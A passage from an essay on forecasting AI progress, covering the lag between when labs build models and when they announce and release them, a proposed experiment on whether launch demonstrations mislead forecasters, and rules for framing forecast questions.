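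Estimates of how far ahead the labs are are mostly inference. Applying Voice Engine's 15 months to every public model would be a mistake, because OpenAI had particular reasons to keep it quiet, and companies often gain by showing impressive work early. A model that works inside the lab may also be slow and unreliable, as Sora was when OpenAI previewed it, so its existence may not mean that a public release is near.

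The time a model spends in the lab before it is announced affects trends in the same way as release lag. If that time is six months for every model, announcement dates still give the right pace. But a company can cut its release lag to zero just by not announcing a model until it is ready to release, which lengthens the hidden period.

This could easily have happened with Sora 2. Suppose, hypothetically, that Sora worked 30 days before OpenAI showed it and Sora 2 worked 150 days before. The two models would have been 473 days apart in the lab, compared with 593 days by announcement and 295 by release. Release dates would make progress look too fast, and announcement dates too slow.

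### Testing whether demonstrations hurt forecasts

Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI progress. *AI forecasting two years in* describes commissioned forecasts of the best scores on several tests, including one of contest mathematics and one of exam questions up to graduate level. After a year, the real scores were near the top of the range that the forecasters had thought possible, or beyond what they considered at all likely. The experts its writer talked to had also expected less progress. These tests had published scores, so the result can't separate the effect of a demonstration from everything else the forecasters knew, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasts should always be corrected downward.

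To isolate the effect, researchers could run an experiment on the day of each new launch. They would randomly divide forecasters into three groups. One would read a plain description of the model, another would see the launch page, and the last would see the launch page along with unselected samples and a count of successes. Everyone would then answer the same questions, for example:

- Will the public be able to use the model within six months?
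- Will it succeed on more than half of a fixed list of prompts when outsiders test it?
- Will a rival beat it in a blind vote within a year?

The researchers could score the answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a lower score is better. On the film question, raising the forecast from 30% to 40% improves the score from 0.49 to 0.36 if the film gets made and worsens it from 0.09 to 0.16 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the score on average if the true chance is above 35%.

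If the launch-page group scored worse than the group with only a description, demonstrations would be making forecasts less accurate. If the third group did best, the problem would be how the samples were selected, not that they were shown early. The study would need dozens of launches, because everyone who expected Sora by summer was wrong for the same reason, and a thousand such forecasts provide little more evidence than one. Researchers could get an answer more cheaply from old prediction markets by comparing prices just before and after each demonstration with the eventual outcomes, though other news in the same week would make the demonstration's effect harder to isolate.

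### Rules for forecasters

Forecasters can avoid most of these errors without waiting for such a study.

1. Record the announcement and the release separately, along with the date the model first worked if the maker discloses it. Work out the trend both ways. If the releases are speeding up and the announcements aren't, the lag is shrinking, and the speedup will end when the lag reaches zero.
2. Treat a selected clip as evidence that the model can do something at least once. It should move a forecast about what is possible much more than one about reliability, price or the date of release. Larger updates on those can wait until outsiders choose the prompts or the maker publishes its failures.
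3. Say in the question what access is required. The model might only have to exist, or someone with access might have to run it, or the public might have to be able to buy it in at least one country below a stated price.
4. Fix the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge before anyone sees the results. Alexander and Vitor did nearly all of this, and still spent three years finding out how much depended on a llama's tail.
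5. When a forecast relies on public tools alone, allow for the possibility that a lab already has something better, and label that allowance as a guess.

A question that follows these rules might be: "By 31 December 2027, will a model meet both of these conditions? Any adult in at least one country can use it to make a one-minute video with sound from a single prompt for less than $20. Its first attempt satisfies a named judge for at least 12 of 20 prompts that the judge wrote in advance."
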